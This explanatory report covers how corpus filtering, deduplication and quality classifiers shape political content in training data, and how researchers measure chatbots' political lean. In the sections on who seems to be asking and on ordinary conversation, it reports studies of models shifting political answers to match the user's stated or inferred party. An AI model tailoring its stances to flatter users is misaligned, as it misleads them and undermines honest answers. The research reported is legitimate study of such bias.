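# Training Data Composition and Political Bias in Generated Text

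## What do language models learn from, and what counts as political bias?

A language model is a computer program that estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, called corpora (singular corpus). A model processes and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training data composition means which sources, languages, authors and viewpoints a corpus contains, and in what amounts. Political bias in generated text usually means a consistent tilt towards one side of politics, though people also use the phrase for false statements and for unfair treatment of social groups.

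The connection between training data and political bias in generated text is less direct than it seems. Before training begins, developers discard most of the web pages they start with and repeat some of the rest. Pretraining, the main stage of training, teaches a model to predict the next token in a corpus. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In the later stages, together called post-training, the model learns how to respond to users from example answers and preference judgements.

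### From web page to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been growing since 2007. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts its size at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion more added each month. Some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also run their own crawlers.

The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models in 2025 with all of its data and code, providing an unusually complete record of how training data is selected. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports starting from 252.6 billion crawled documents and keeping 9.7 billion, about one in 26. A local newspaper's article in favour of rent control would go through the same selection process.

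First, a program extracts the article from a web page's code, which is also full of menus, cookie notices and advertisements. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) trained otherwise identical small models on two extractions of the same crawl, and the extraction with less leftover menu text produced the better model.

Simple rules then remove pages that come from blocked addresses, are too short or too long, contain too many symbols or repeat themselves. A classifier estimates the probability that the text is English. In the Olmo pipeline, these checks removed 84.6 per cent of documents. The settings are a matter of judgement. Albalak and colleagues list English cut-offs of 0.99 for the corpus C4, 0.65 for RefinedWeb and 0.5 for Dolma. A strict cut-off risks losing more writing in minority dialects. *CuraWeb*, by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company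 Meituan, compared two sets of rules on the same 39.1 billion documents. The conventional set kept 12.7 billion, while the team's own looser set kept 34.2 billion.

Deduplication, the removal of copies, takes out much of what is left. In the Olmo pool, removing exact copies cut the total by two thirds, to 12.8 billion documents, and removing near-copies and repeated passages cut it to 9.7 billion. If forty websites had reprinted the rent-control article word for word, only one copy would remain, and the corpus would no longer show how widely the article had circulated. Deduplication could still leave in all forty versions if each site had reworded the same argument.

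But removing more copies does not always improve the data. Common Crawl consists of periodic snapshots, and Penedo and colleagues at first deduplicated across all 96 of them at once. In one old snapshot, this removed 90% of the text, and the 10% that remained was worse than what they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. For their own corpus, FineWeb, they deduplicated each snapshot separately, so a page that stayed online for years can appear in it many times.

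The Olmo team next sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics, including politics, and into 20 quality bands within each topic. A quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which crawled pages stay in a corpus, and its makers set the standard of quality by choosing examples. The Olmo team took its good examples from question-and-answer collections and chatbot conversations, and its bad ones from a sample of ordinary web text. Such filters can favour some groups of writers over others. Li and colleagues also object that a single quality score narrows the range of subjects in a corpus.

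Mixing sets how much of each source and topic the model trains on. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different proportions, scored them on tasks in mathematics, coding and question answering, and used a statistical fit to choose the proportions predicted to score best. This sharply raised the share of science and software pages. Within each topic, the team then dropped low-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The final mix of 5.93 trillion tokens is 76.1 per cent Common Crawl, 13.6 per cent academic documents and 6.9 per cent code, with Wikipedia and Wikibooks at 0.04 per cent. The team based all these choices on test scores, so the amount of political text and each side's share of it were by-products.

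Other open corpora follow the same outline but use different rules. The table draws on summaries by Penedo and colleagues and, for Dolma's sources, on *Dolma* (2024).

| Corpus | Contents | Distinctive selection rules |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | One Common Crawl snapshot from 2019 | Keeps only lines that end in punctuation; drops any page with a word from a "bad words" list |
| The Pile | One snapshot, plus other sources such as academic texts, books and code | Keeps web pages that resemble pages linked from Reddit |
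| RefinedWeb | Common Crawl pages | Removes both exact and near copies |
| FineWeb | 96 snapshots, 15 trillion tokens | Removes near-copies within each snapshot; its makers tested filters by training small models |
| Dolma | Web pages, papers, code, public-domain books, social media and encyclopedias, three trillion tokens | Removes toxic text with rules and classifiers |

The Pile's rule shows how an editorial judgement can enter a corpus indirectly. The rule compared web pages with WebText, an OpenAI collection of pages that had earned at least three points of "karma" when someone linked to them on Reddit. Reddit users' votes thus helped to define good writing for a corpus that is mostly not from Reddit.

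The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their training data mixes. Penedo and colleagues describe curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets, and note that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose parameters anyone can download, came without their pretraining data. *OLMo* (2024) adds that the documentation is often too sparse for others to reproduce the work. Outside researchers therefore measure political content in open corpora. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that most developers use a crawl that overlaps with Common Crawl, so the findings from open corpora probably apply in part to commercial models. But outside researchers do not know how each company filtered, repeated or supplemented those pages.

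### Why frequency matters

A viewpoint's share of the corpus matters because of the quantity that pretraining minimises. Let p(x) be the share of a text x in the corpus, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Pretraining adjusts the model to lower the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define as the average of −log q(x) over the corpus:

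L(q) = −Σ p(x) log q(x)

A text adds a large amount to the training loss when the model assigns it a low probability, and a text that appears often in the data adds to the loss each time it appears. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so better next-token predictions also lower the loss on whole documents.

The loss splits into two parts, a standard identity that *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) gives for language models:

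L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), depends only on the corpus, so training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], is never negative because log t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = q(x)/p(x) gives −D ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0. D is zero only when q equals p everywhere, so the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus.

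Suppose that 100 documents in a corpus take a side on rent control, 64 in favour and 36 against. They all have the same opening and end in the single word "support" or "oppose". If the model gives "support" the probability q, its average loss on that word is −0.64 log q − 0.36 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when 0.64/q = 0.36/(1 − q), or q = 0.64. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0.653 at that point, compared with 0.693 at q = 0.5 and 0.896 at q = 0.9. If the model ruled out "oppose" by setting q to 1, the loss would be infinite.

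The answer a user sees then depends on how the software turns probabilities into words. If it samples, drawing each answer at random according to the model's probabilities, about 64 answers in 100 will support rent control and 36 will oppose it. If it always picks the most likely answer, all 100 will support it. Many systems have a setting called temperature that allows for results between these extremes. At a temperature of 1, the software samples from the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the more likely answer, so at 0.5 about 76 answers in 100 will support rent control.

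*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) scores such splits by counting the documents that support a policy (S) and those that oppose it (O), then computing (S − O)/(S + O). The score runs from −1, when every document opposes the policy, to 1, when every document supports it. For the rent-control documents it is (64 − 36)/100 = 0.28. The same formula gives about 0.28 for the answers of the model that samples and 1 for those of the model that picks the most likely answer, although both models learned the same thing. The score leaves out neutral documents, so it would still be 0.28 if the corpus held a million pages on rent control that took no side.

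Repeating documents during mixing changes the score just as adding new ones would. If ten of the 64 supporting documents were in the top quality band and the developers included each of them seven times, the model would train on 124 supporting texts and 36 opposing ones. The score would rise from 0.28 to 0.55 even though no one had made a political choice.

Real models only approximate this ideal. Matching the corpus exactly would take a prohibitive amount of training data, as Kalai and colleagues note, so a model has to generalise from similar passages. It also predicts from context, so a prompt written like a landlords' newsletter produces a different mix of views from one written like a tenants' forum, and either mix may not match that of the whole corpus.

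There is some evidence that base models track frequencies in their training data. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, put factual and mathematical questions to models of between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters and sampled many answers to each. When base models answered directly, without step-by-step reasoning, the share of samples that agreed on an answer was a good guide to how often that answer was right. Reinforcement learning after pretraining broke this relationship. The questions had correct answers, unlike questions about rent control, so the experiment supports the mechanism but does not show that base models reproduce the political splits in their training data.

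The way rewards are calculated suggests why post-training would disturb these frequencies. Supervised fine-tuning, usually the first step, trains the model to imitate example answers using the same next-token loss, so frequencies in the examples still matter. Reinforcement learning instead scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose that graders reward "support" 64 times in 100 and "oppose" 36 times. If a model answers "support" with probability q, its average reward is 0.64q + 0.36(1 − q), or 0.36 + 0.28q. This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model toward always answering "support", even though the graders were divided. Developers often add a penalty for moving far from the earlier model, which lowers the best value of q below 1.

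### Lean, error and discrimination

Political lean is a consistent tilt of stances towards one side of a political spectrum. A stance is support for or opposition to a stated policy. Ceron and colleagues tested models on statements from European voting advice applications, such as one that childcare should be free for all parents for at least three days a week. A model that agrees however the question is worded, and answers similar questions the same way, leans towards a larger welfare state. Policy questions like this have no factually correct answer. The researchers prefer "stance" to "bias" because people often assume that a bias needs correcting.

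Factual errors, by contrast, can be checked against a correct answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong. Base models can repeat errors in their training corpus, but an error-free corpus would not prevent such answers. If a fifth of the birthdays in a corpus appear there only once, the researchers expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A false political claim in a model's output therefore does not prove that the claim was in the training data.

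Discriminatory output is generated text, or a decision, that treats people worse because of the group they belong to. For example, a hiring tool might give the same CV a lower score when the name suggests an ethnic minority. Researchers can test for this by changing only the name. Ziems and colleagues distinguish allocational harms, such as a lost job, from representational harms, such as a demeaning stereotype.

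A false claim that immigrants commit most of a country's crime is a factual error that also demeans a group and serves one side of a political argument. But a model could show political bias without the other two faults, for example by favouring higher taxes while getting every figure right and treating all job applicants alike. Bias is harder to judge when parties dispute a well-established fact. Accurate answers will then agree with one party more often, and a test that counts such questions as political will record their accuracy as political bias.

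### Overrepresented compared with what?

A view is overrepresented in a corpus if its share of the corpus is larger than its share of a stated comparison group, so the result can depend on which group is chosen. Take the corpus in which 64 per cent of the documents with a stance support rent control. Suppose, with invented figures, that 64 per cent of all adults support it, along with 70 per cent of internet users, 52 per cent of voters and 20 per cent of economists. Support for rent control is then proportionately represented relative to adults, underrepresented relative to internet users and overrepresented relative to voters. Its share of the corpus is more than three times its share among economists.

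The right baseline for judging political bias depends on the concern. Someone concerned about elections will use voters' views. Expert opinion is a better guide to how rent control affects housing supply, though it cannot settle how to weigh tenants' interests against landlords'. The unfiltered crawl is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of a quality filter.

Internet users are an imperfect baseline for web text because most of them write little of it. Ziems and colleagues stress that Common Crawl is not a random sample of the internet, since it favours wikis, news sites and blogs and leans heavily towards English. An active minority produces most web content, and Western, educated and rich people are overrepresented in it. A blogger can add thirty posts on rent control to a corpus that contains nothing from tenants who never post. English-language text also comes from many countries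 with separate electorates, so a position near the centre in one country may be on the fringe in another.

Even a stance score of zero implies a baseline of equal numbers of supporting and opposing documents, which matches public opinion only where the public is evenly divided. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend equal balance as a goal, because giving every opinion equal room would include defenses of Nazism.

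## Do today's models lean politically, and can the tests be trusted?

Most tests place most chatbots somewhat left of centre, but the size of the lean depends on what researchers ask and on who appears to be asking. Researchers mainly measure it by giving models opinion questionnaires, having them vote on real parliamentary motions, rating their answers to open questions, or recording the answers real users get.

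### Four ways to measure lean

Questionnaires are the most common way to test a model's political leaning. Törnberg and Schimmel gave three of them to six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026). One was the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 agree-or-disagree statements. The others were a 25-question quiz and 1,540 survey questions from Pew, a US polling organisation. All six models came out left of centre on all three.

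For the survey questions, the researchers compared each model's answers with those of Democrats and Republicans using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match another. In an invented example, a question has four ordered options and the model picks the first. If 60 per cent of Democrats chose the first option, 30 per cent the second and 10 per cent the third, their distance from the model is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 steps. If Republicans split 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent across the four options, their distance is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2 steps, so the model is closer to the Democrats. The six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of the survey questions, and on 75 to 82 per cent of the 293 that divided the parties most.

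Voting tests use decisions that politicians actually faced instead of quiz questions. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish. They cut each motion down to the clauses that propose action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language, and told the models to vote for or against. They used the parties' own votes to work out how voting patterns relate to the positions that political scientists assign to those parties, then placed the models on the same map. The models clustered in the centre and centre-left in all three countries, well away from the conservative right. Their economic scores in the Dutch test ran from about 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), which is a mild lean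 at most.

Ratings of open-ended answers come closer to what users read. In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the rest. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave only left-leaning arguments in 40 per cent of its answers. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, including one on trans rights that matched Musk's public position, but still leaned left more often than right.

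An earlier and much larger study, Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), reports 180,126 ratings by 10,007 Americans, who compared anonymised answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted and Google's Gemini models as the most neutral.

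The evidence on Grok is less consistent. The company Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tilted left when their answers were biased, but Grok mostly tilted right, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Grok's lean seems to depend on the questions.

Field audits test the product that people use, including its memory of their earlier conversations. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a Princeton University audit of 160 ChatGPT users in five American states with competitive Senate races, carried out in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the government and how to vote from each person's account, twice with ChatGPT's memory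 on and twice with it off. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

ChatGPT answers differently each time, so the researchers used the gap between two memory-off answers to measure chance variation. The gap between a memory-on and a memory-off answer was 0.12 standard deviations larger, or about a tenth of a point on the judges' scale. With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. These figures are preliminary, and they measure how far ChatGPT tailors its answers rather than its average lean.

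Most of these results describe models that newer ones have replaced. The voting study used models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released successors to the versions in the Post's test. Old results may not carry over to newer versions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that Grok was the only one of seven chatbots to have changed notably on political quizzes. Few tests cover the newest models, though the Princeton audit tested whatever version of ChatGPT its participants were using that week.

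### Wording and the choice of test

A questionnaire score can change when researchers reword the instructions or reorder the answers. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ran the Political Compass Test on eight models in 300 configurations, varying the instructions, answer format, option order and language. All four affected the scores, and the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format had a strong influence. A model's exact position on the compass in any single run therefore means little. But most of the models still landed on the libertarian left when their scores were averaged over all configurations, so an unlucky choice of wording cannot explain the direction of the lean.

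A score near the centre can also mislead. A model that guesses at random will average out to the middle of the compass, and so will one that always picks the first option, if researchers shuffle the order of the options. The smallest models in the study scored near the centre, possibly because they hardly responded to the content of the statements.

Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 statements in the test where agreement is the right-wing answer and only 20 where it is the left-wing one, so a model that tends to agree should score slightly to the right. The models scored on the left anyway, which makes that result more convincing.

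Changing the kind of test can affect the results more than changing the wording. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares models' answers to Smartvote, a 75-question Swiss policy questionnaire that candidates for parliament also fill in, with their votes on 48 real Swiss referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. The models read official information about each proposal before voting.

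On the questionnaire, the models generally agreed less with parties further to the right. Barmettler measured this with a rank correlation, which would be −1 if agreement dropped with every step to the right, and found an average of −0.77 across eight leading models. On the referendums, the average was +0.34, and most models agreed most with centrist parties. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

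Some models rejected most proposed changes, whether progressive or conservative. Grok voted yes on only 3 of the 48 proposals, rejecting 91 per cent of the progressive ones and 94 per cent of the conservative ones. A test with only progressive proposals would have made it look firmly right-wing.

Many of the referendum outcomes may have been in the models' training data, and GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 97.9 per cent of the votes, so some of the apparent centrism could be memory. The parliamentary study also tested concrete proposals, but its models' answers still agreed more with the left and centre than with the right. It used older and mostly smaller models and gave them no background information, so comparing the two studies does not show which difference explains the conflicting results. The studies do rule out using a questionnaire score to predict how a model will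 respond to a particular policy.

### Forced choices and ordinary requests

People rarely ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "disagree", and are more likely to ask it for help with a letter or a speech. Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues combined 107 policy proposals with 77 such writing tasks, all in Swedish (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). They collected about 148,000 texts from six models and used another model to classify each text's stance.

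When the request did not call the proposal good or bad, OpenAI's chat model wrote mostly neutral or balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals, while Grok 4.3 wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour on 50 of them. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but the differences between parties were small, and none remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

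These prompts were less neutral than their label suggests. One example asks for an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which is a request for one side, and no model wrote mostly against any proposal. Comparisons between models are more reliable because all six received the same prompts. Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, it scored +1.2 on a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), while the other five models averaged about zero.

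OpenAI's model looks balanced in the Swedish study and heavily one-sided in the Washington Post's. The studies differed in country, language, task and exact model version, so neither result describes ChatGPT in general. Realistic writing tasks don't always remove the lean. Bruinsma and colleagues note that an earlier US study with a similar set-up found all its models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans.

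### Who seems to be asking

Models tend to adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking, which researchers call sycophancy. This could distort a political test, because the model may tailor its answers to the kind of person likely to give one. Törnberg and Schimmel examined this by adding one sentence before each question, in which the questioner claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

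On the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most, the six models' answers were closer to those of Democrats 70 to 77 per cent of the time when the questioner gave no identity. When the questioner identified as a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, which put all six models right of centre. For a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 per cent. The shift was larger for the Republican partly because the models started on the left and had less room to move further that way.

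The researchers also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner's identity was not stated, the models named the Democrats' preferred answer 75 per cent of the time, not far below the 87 per cent for a declared progressive. When asked to describe the unnamed questioner, they usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. Some of the apparent lean may therefore come from answers tailored to a presumed left-leaning academic.

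A sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" might also work as an instruction to write like a conservative. The researchers accept that this probably explains part of the shift. They also tried questioners with no stated politics: an ordinary American, a student doing homework and a retiree. On the 30 most partisan questions, the American and the retiree moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did, and the student made almost no difference. The left lean therefore remains when the questioner states no politics, although a model's position does vary with who is asking.

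In ordinary conversation, how much models tailor their answers to the user's politics varies by company and topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems. In most of them, the user revealed a randomly assigned political view in small talk before asking a question and pressing twice for a direct answer. On abortion, GPT-5.5 sided with whichever user it was talking to, Google's Gemma 4 refused to take a position with anyone, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave its view to 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else. Grok 4.3 adapted only to conservatives, whereas the older Grok 3 also adapted to liberals.

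Averaging hides such patterns. Suppose a test scores answers about abortion from 0 (a total ban) to 10 (no restrictions). A system that answers 8 to liberals and 2 to conservatives has the same average as one that answers 5 to everybody. A system that refuses to answer also gets a 5 in many tests, because researchers often count a refusal as the midpoint.

The Princeton audit found a much smaller effect than either of these experiments did. Its participants did not announce their politics before each question, so ChatGPT could draw only on what it had retained from earlier conversations. A tenth of a point per answer is hard for a user to notice. The effect of such a difference on an election would depend on how many people ask these questions and how much the answers influence them, and the audit measured neither.

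### Where left and right fit badly

The left–right axis works best in countries where people's opinions on different issues are strongly correlated. Sweden's Social Democrats are slightly left of centre on the economy but have moved right on crime and defence, so a model close to them has no obvious place on a single line. In the Dutch parliamentary test, the models were near progressive parties on economic questions but closer to moderate or mildly traditional parties on cultural ones, a difference that a single score would have hidden.

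Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Side Are You On?*, compare governments with their oppositions instead of using the left-right axis. They collected 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, translated them into English where necessary, and asked nine models for their stance on each post in seven ways, including as a reply and as a comment. They excluded cases in which a model's answers contradicted each other. Most of the models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party, a clear political tilt that the terms "left" and "right" describe poorly.

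Another test swaps the countries in an otherwise identical story. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) described hypothetical violations of international law in which one country attacks another, then reversed the roles. It compared the legal analyses that seven models wrote for each version, over 5,600 pairs of prompts. An AI judge scored each pair from 0 to 15 for unequal treatment. All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than fictional or uncontroversial ones, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. Subtracting the scores for fictional and uncontroversial countries removes most of the ordinary variation between any two long answers, which gives this design an advantage over many tests of left–right lean.

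These studies show that a left–right score has limited meaning outside the countries and issues it was built for. They do not undermine the American findings, because those compare models directly with Democrats and Republicans. Differences between languages make the scores even harder to interpret, and a later section covers them along with state-controlled media.

### When the evidence is one-sided

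A one-sided answer is not always biased. Timoneda set a different standard for each topic before collecting data. On abortion, the standard was near the middle of the scale, because people disagree about values. On climate change, it was the end of the scale that matches the scientific consensus that warming is serious and caused by humans. Five of the six systems kept to their answers on climate change and on the evil of Nazism whatever the user believed. Grok conceded the most to climate sceptics. Giving both sides equal weight would have made its answers less accurate, even if they looked more balanced.

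Even a few questions on which the evidence favours one side can distort a test that counts one-sided answers. Suppose a test has 30 questions and strong evidence supports the left-leaning answer to six of them. A model that follows the evidence on those six and presents both sides of the other 24 would score 20 per cent "exclusively left-leaning" despite having no political preference. The Decoder raises a similar concern about the Washington Post's test, because the right-leaning position on some of its topics conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

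That concern does not explain all of GPT-5.5's 80 per cent. The model also backed higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer health system, and argued against the death penalty. Evidence can inform these debates, for instance on whether executions deter murder. But it cannot settle how to weigh retribution against the risk of killing an innocent person, so one-sided answers to such questions do show a political lean.

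Balance can also go too far. When asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour, saying that conquest could strengthen the American economy. The Post's method counts this as a success, though many people would see it as a failure of judgement.

### What developers count as bias

AI companies test their own models for political bias, but they do not all measure the same thing. Timoneda describes the two most explicit public policies, those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, its rulebook for model behaviour, models should not have an agenda and no topic is off limits. Its self-test uses about 500 prompts with variants that differ in political slant, and grades the answers for bias. Anthropic aims for what it calls even-handedness. It gives a model pairs of requests from opposing sides, compares the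 responses, and tracks how often the model refuses. xAI has also promised political neutrality, although its leadership presented Grok as an alternative to assistants it considered too "woke".

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. A chatbot that argues for rent control whenever someone asks about it would look biased in the Washington Post's test, but it could still do well on Anthropic's if it wrote an equally good essay against rent control on request.

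*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also defines bias as inconsistency. A model is biased if it applies different standards to the two sides, but not merely because it holds a strong opinion. In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write a matching attack on Islam, offering a more qualified critique instead. The researchers scored models on whether they used similar rhetoric for paired left-wing and right-wing topics, and on how helpful they were across those pairs. The table shows these scores beside the Post's results.

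| Model | Only left-leaning arguments (Washington Post) | Similar rhetoric for both sides (Phan and colleagues) | Helpfulness across paired topics (Phan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 40.5% | 72.8% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini are far apart in the first column and nearly level in the other two. A model can mention both sides in each answer and still use warmer language for one of them, which people can see only by comparing two answers. GPT-5.5 also judged the last two columns, though the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

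OpenAI and Anthropic also both test their own models with single questions and no prior conversation, so a model could pass both tests and still give different answers about abortion to users it infers are conservative or liberal. Neither company's published policy explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

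## Whose writing is overrepresented, and how do models treat everyone else?

Training corpora appear to overrepresent educated, urban writers from English-speaking countries. No one records who wrote the pages in a corpus, so researchers infer this by surveying the users of large websites, reading what site owners write about themselves, and testing which kinds of writing a filter keeps. The effect on a model's output is harder to establish, because few studies trace a specific gap in the data to a specific fault in a model.

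### Who writes online

Reddit has had more influence on training data than its size suggests, through WebText, a collection of text that its users selected by voting. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (2025), a survey of 5,022 American adults, found that 26 per cent used Reddit in 2025, up from 18 per cent in 2021. About 40 per cent of college graduates used it, compared with 28 per cent of people with some college education and 15 per cent of those with a high school education or less. Young adults, men and Democrats were also more likely to use it than older people, women and Republicans.

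Those figures count everyone who ever uses the site, including people who only read it. They are also too recent for WebText, which OpenAI described in 2019. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites figures from 2016, when 71 per cent of Reddit users were men, 43 per cent identified as liberal and 19 per cent as conservative.

Other people wrote most of the pages that Reddit users voted for. In OpenWebText, a public reconstruction of WebText, 1 per cent of the 311,000 web domains supply 75 per cent of the documents. The BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times supply the most. The collection therefore reflects who works in journalism as well as which articles Reddit users liked. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 per cent of the US population but 17 per cent of newsroom staff.

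Other sources that developers favour are also narrow. A small number of editors write most of Wikipedia, and few of them are women or live in rural areas. The most common authors in Books3, a collection of copyrighted e-books in The Pile, are American and British writers, especially of romance, mysteries and children's books.

For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites from Common Crawl that had a page describing their creator. Organisations ran about three quarters of them. Among the individuals, the largest occupational group was arts, design, entertainment, sports and media. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most common locations, followed by India. Sites without an "about" page are missing from the data, so the study probably undercounts casual writers.

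These figures describe authors, not the opinions they express. A young liberal graduate may write only about video games, and much of the commercial text has no political slant.

### How a quality classifier scores a page

The filter that OpenAI used for GPT-3, its 2020 model, is one of the better documented quality classifiers. Gururangan's team rebuilt it from OpenAI's description. For examples of good text, they took 80 million words each from Wikipedia, Books3 and OpenWebText. For contrast, they took 240 million words of ordinary Common Crawl pages. The classifier counts the words and short phrases on a page and learns a weight for each one. It then adds up the weighted counts and converts the total, s, into a score between 0 and 1:

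P(high quality) = 1/(1 + e^−s), where s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the count of one word or phrase, w is its weight, and b is a constant. Words more typical of the good examples get positive weights. Suppose a newspaper report on rent control contains many phrases like "the council voted" and reaches a total of 2, which gives it a score of 0.88. A tenant's blog post about the same vote, full of phrases like "my landlord", might total −2 and score 0.12. OpenAI then sampled pages according to their scores, so the blog post would have had a small chance of entering the corpus.

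The rebuilt classifier sorted 91.7 per cent of unseen text correctly. It measured "quality" as resemblance to three collections of text, and its training included no information about which pages were accurate or useful.

To find out whose writing this favours, the researchers scored 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. School newspapers are convenient to compare because they are the same kind of publication and each school's location can be matched to census data. The researchers used a regression on 968 of the schools to separate the effects of wealth, education and location. A newspaper's average score was about 1 percentage point higher where local house prices were twice as high, where the share of adults with degrees was 17 percentage points higher, or where the share of county residents living in urban areas was 14 points higher.

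Each effect is small, but they add up. For example, one hypothetical school has 2,000 students and is in a fully urban county, in a neighbourhood where 60 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another has 500 students and is in a fully rural county, in a neighbourhood where 15 per cent of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. The regression predicts a gap of about 14 percentage points between their average scores, half of which comes from the urban–rural difference.

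The regression explained only 14 per cent of the variation between schools, and the schools are not a random sample because they all used the same website template. Newspapers in Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher, but this is a raw correlation and may only reflect that such counties tend to be more urban and educated.

Subject and style affected scores more than location did. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points, while doubling its length added 9. Even if no one intended it, a filter like this would therefore raise the share of election commentary in a corpus and lower the share of personal testimony.

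The classifier would not screen out political falsehoods. Gururangan and colleagues scored about 9,900 articles from news sites that fact-checkers rate as reliable and 7,700 from sites rated unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two groups' scores. Because the classifier only counts words, it can score an invented story written in the style of a news report as highly as a real one.

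The test covered an earlier generation of filters. Olmo 3's filter is based on different examples of good text, so it may select quite different writing.

### Topics, occupations and regions

Lucy and colleagues later tested whether these preferences hold outside school newspapers. They took one page from each of their 10.3 million websites and ran it through ten filters, six that judged quality and four that identified English. For most of the filters, they examined which pages a developer would keep by taking only the top-scoring tenth, and which a developer would remove by dropping the bottom tenth. If a filter favoured no group, 10 per cent of each group's pages would fall in the top tenth and 10 per cent in the bottom tenth.

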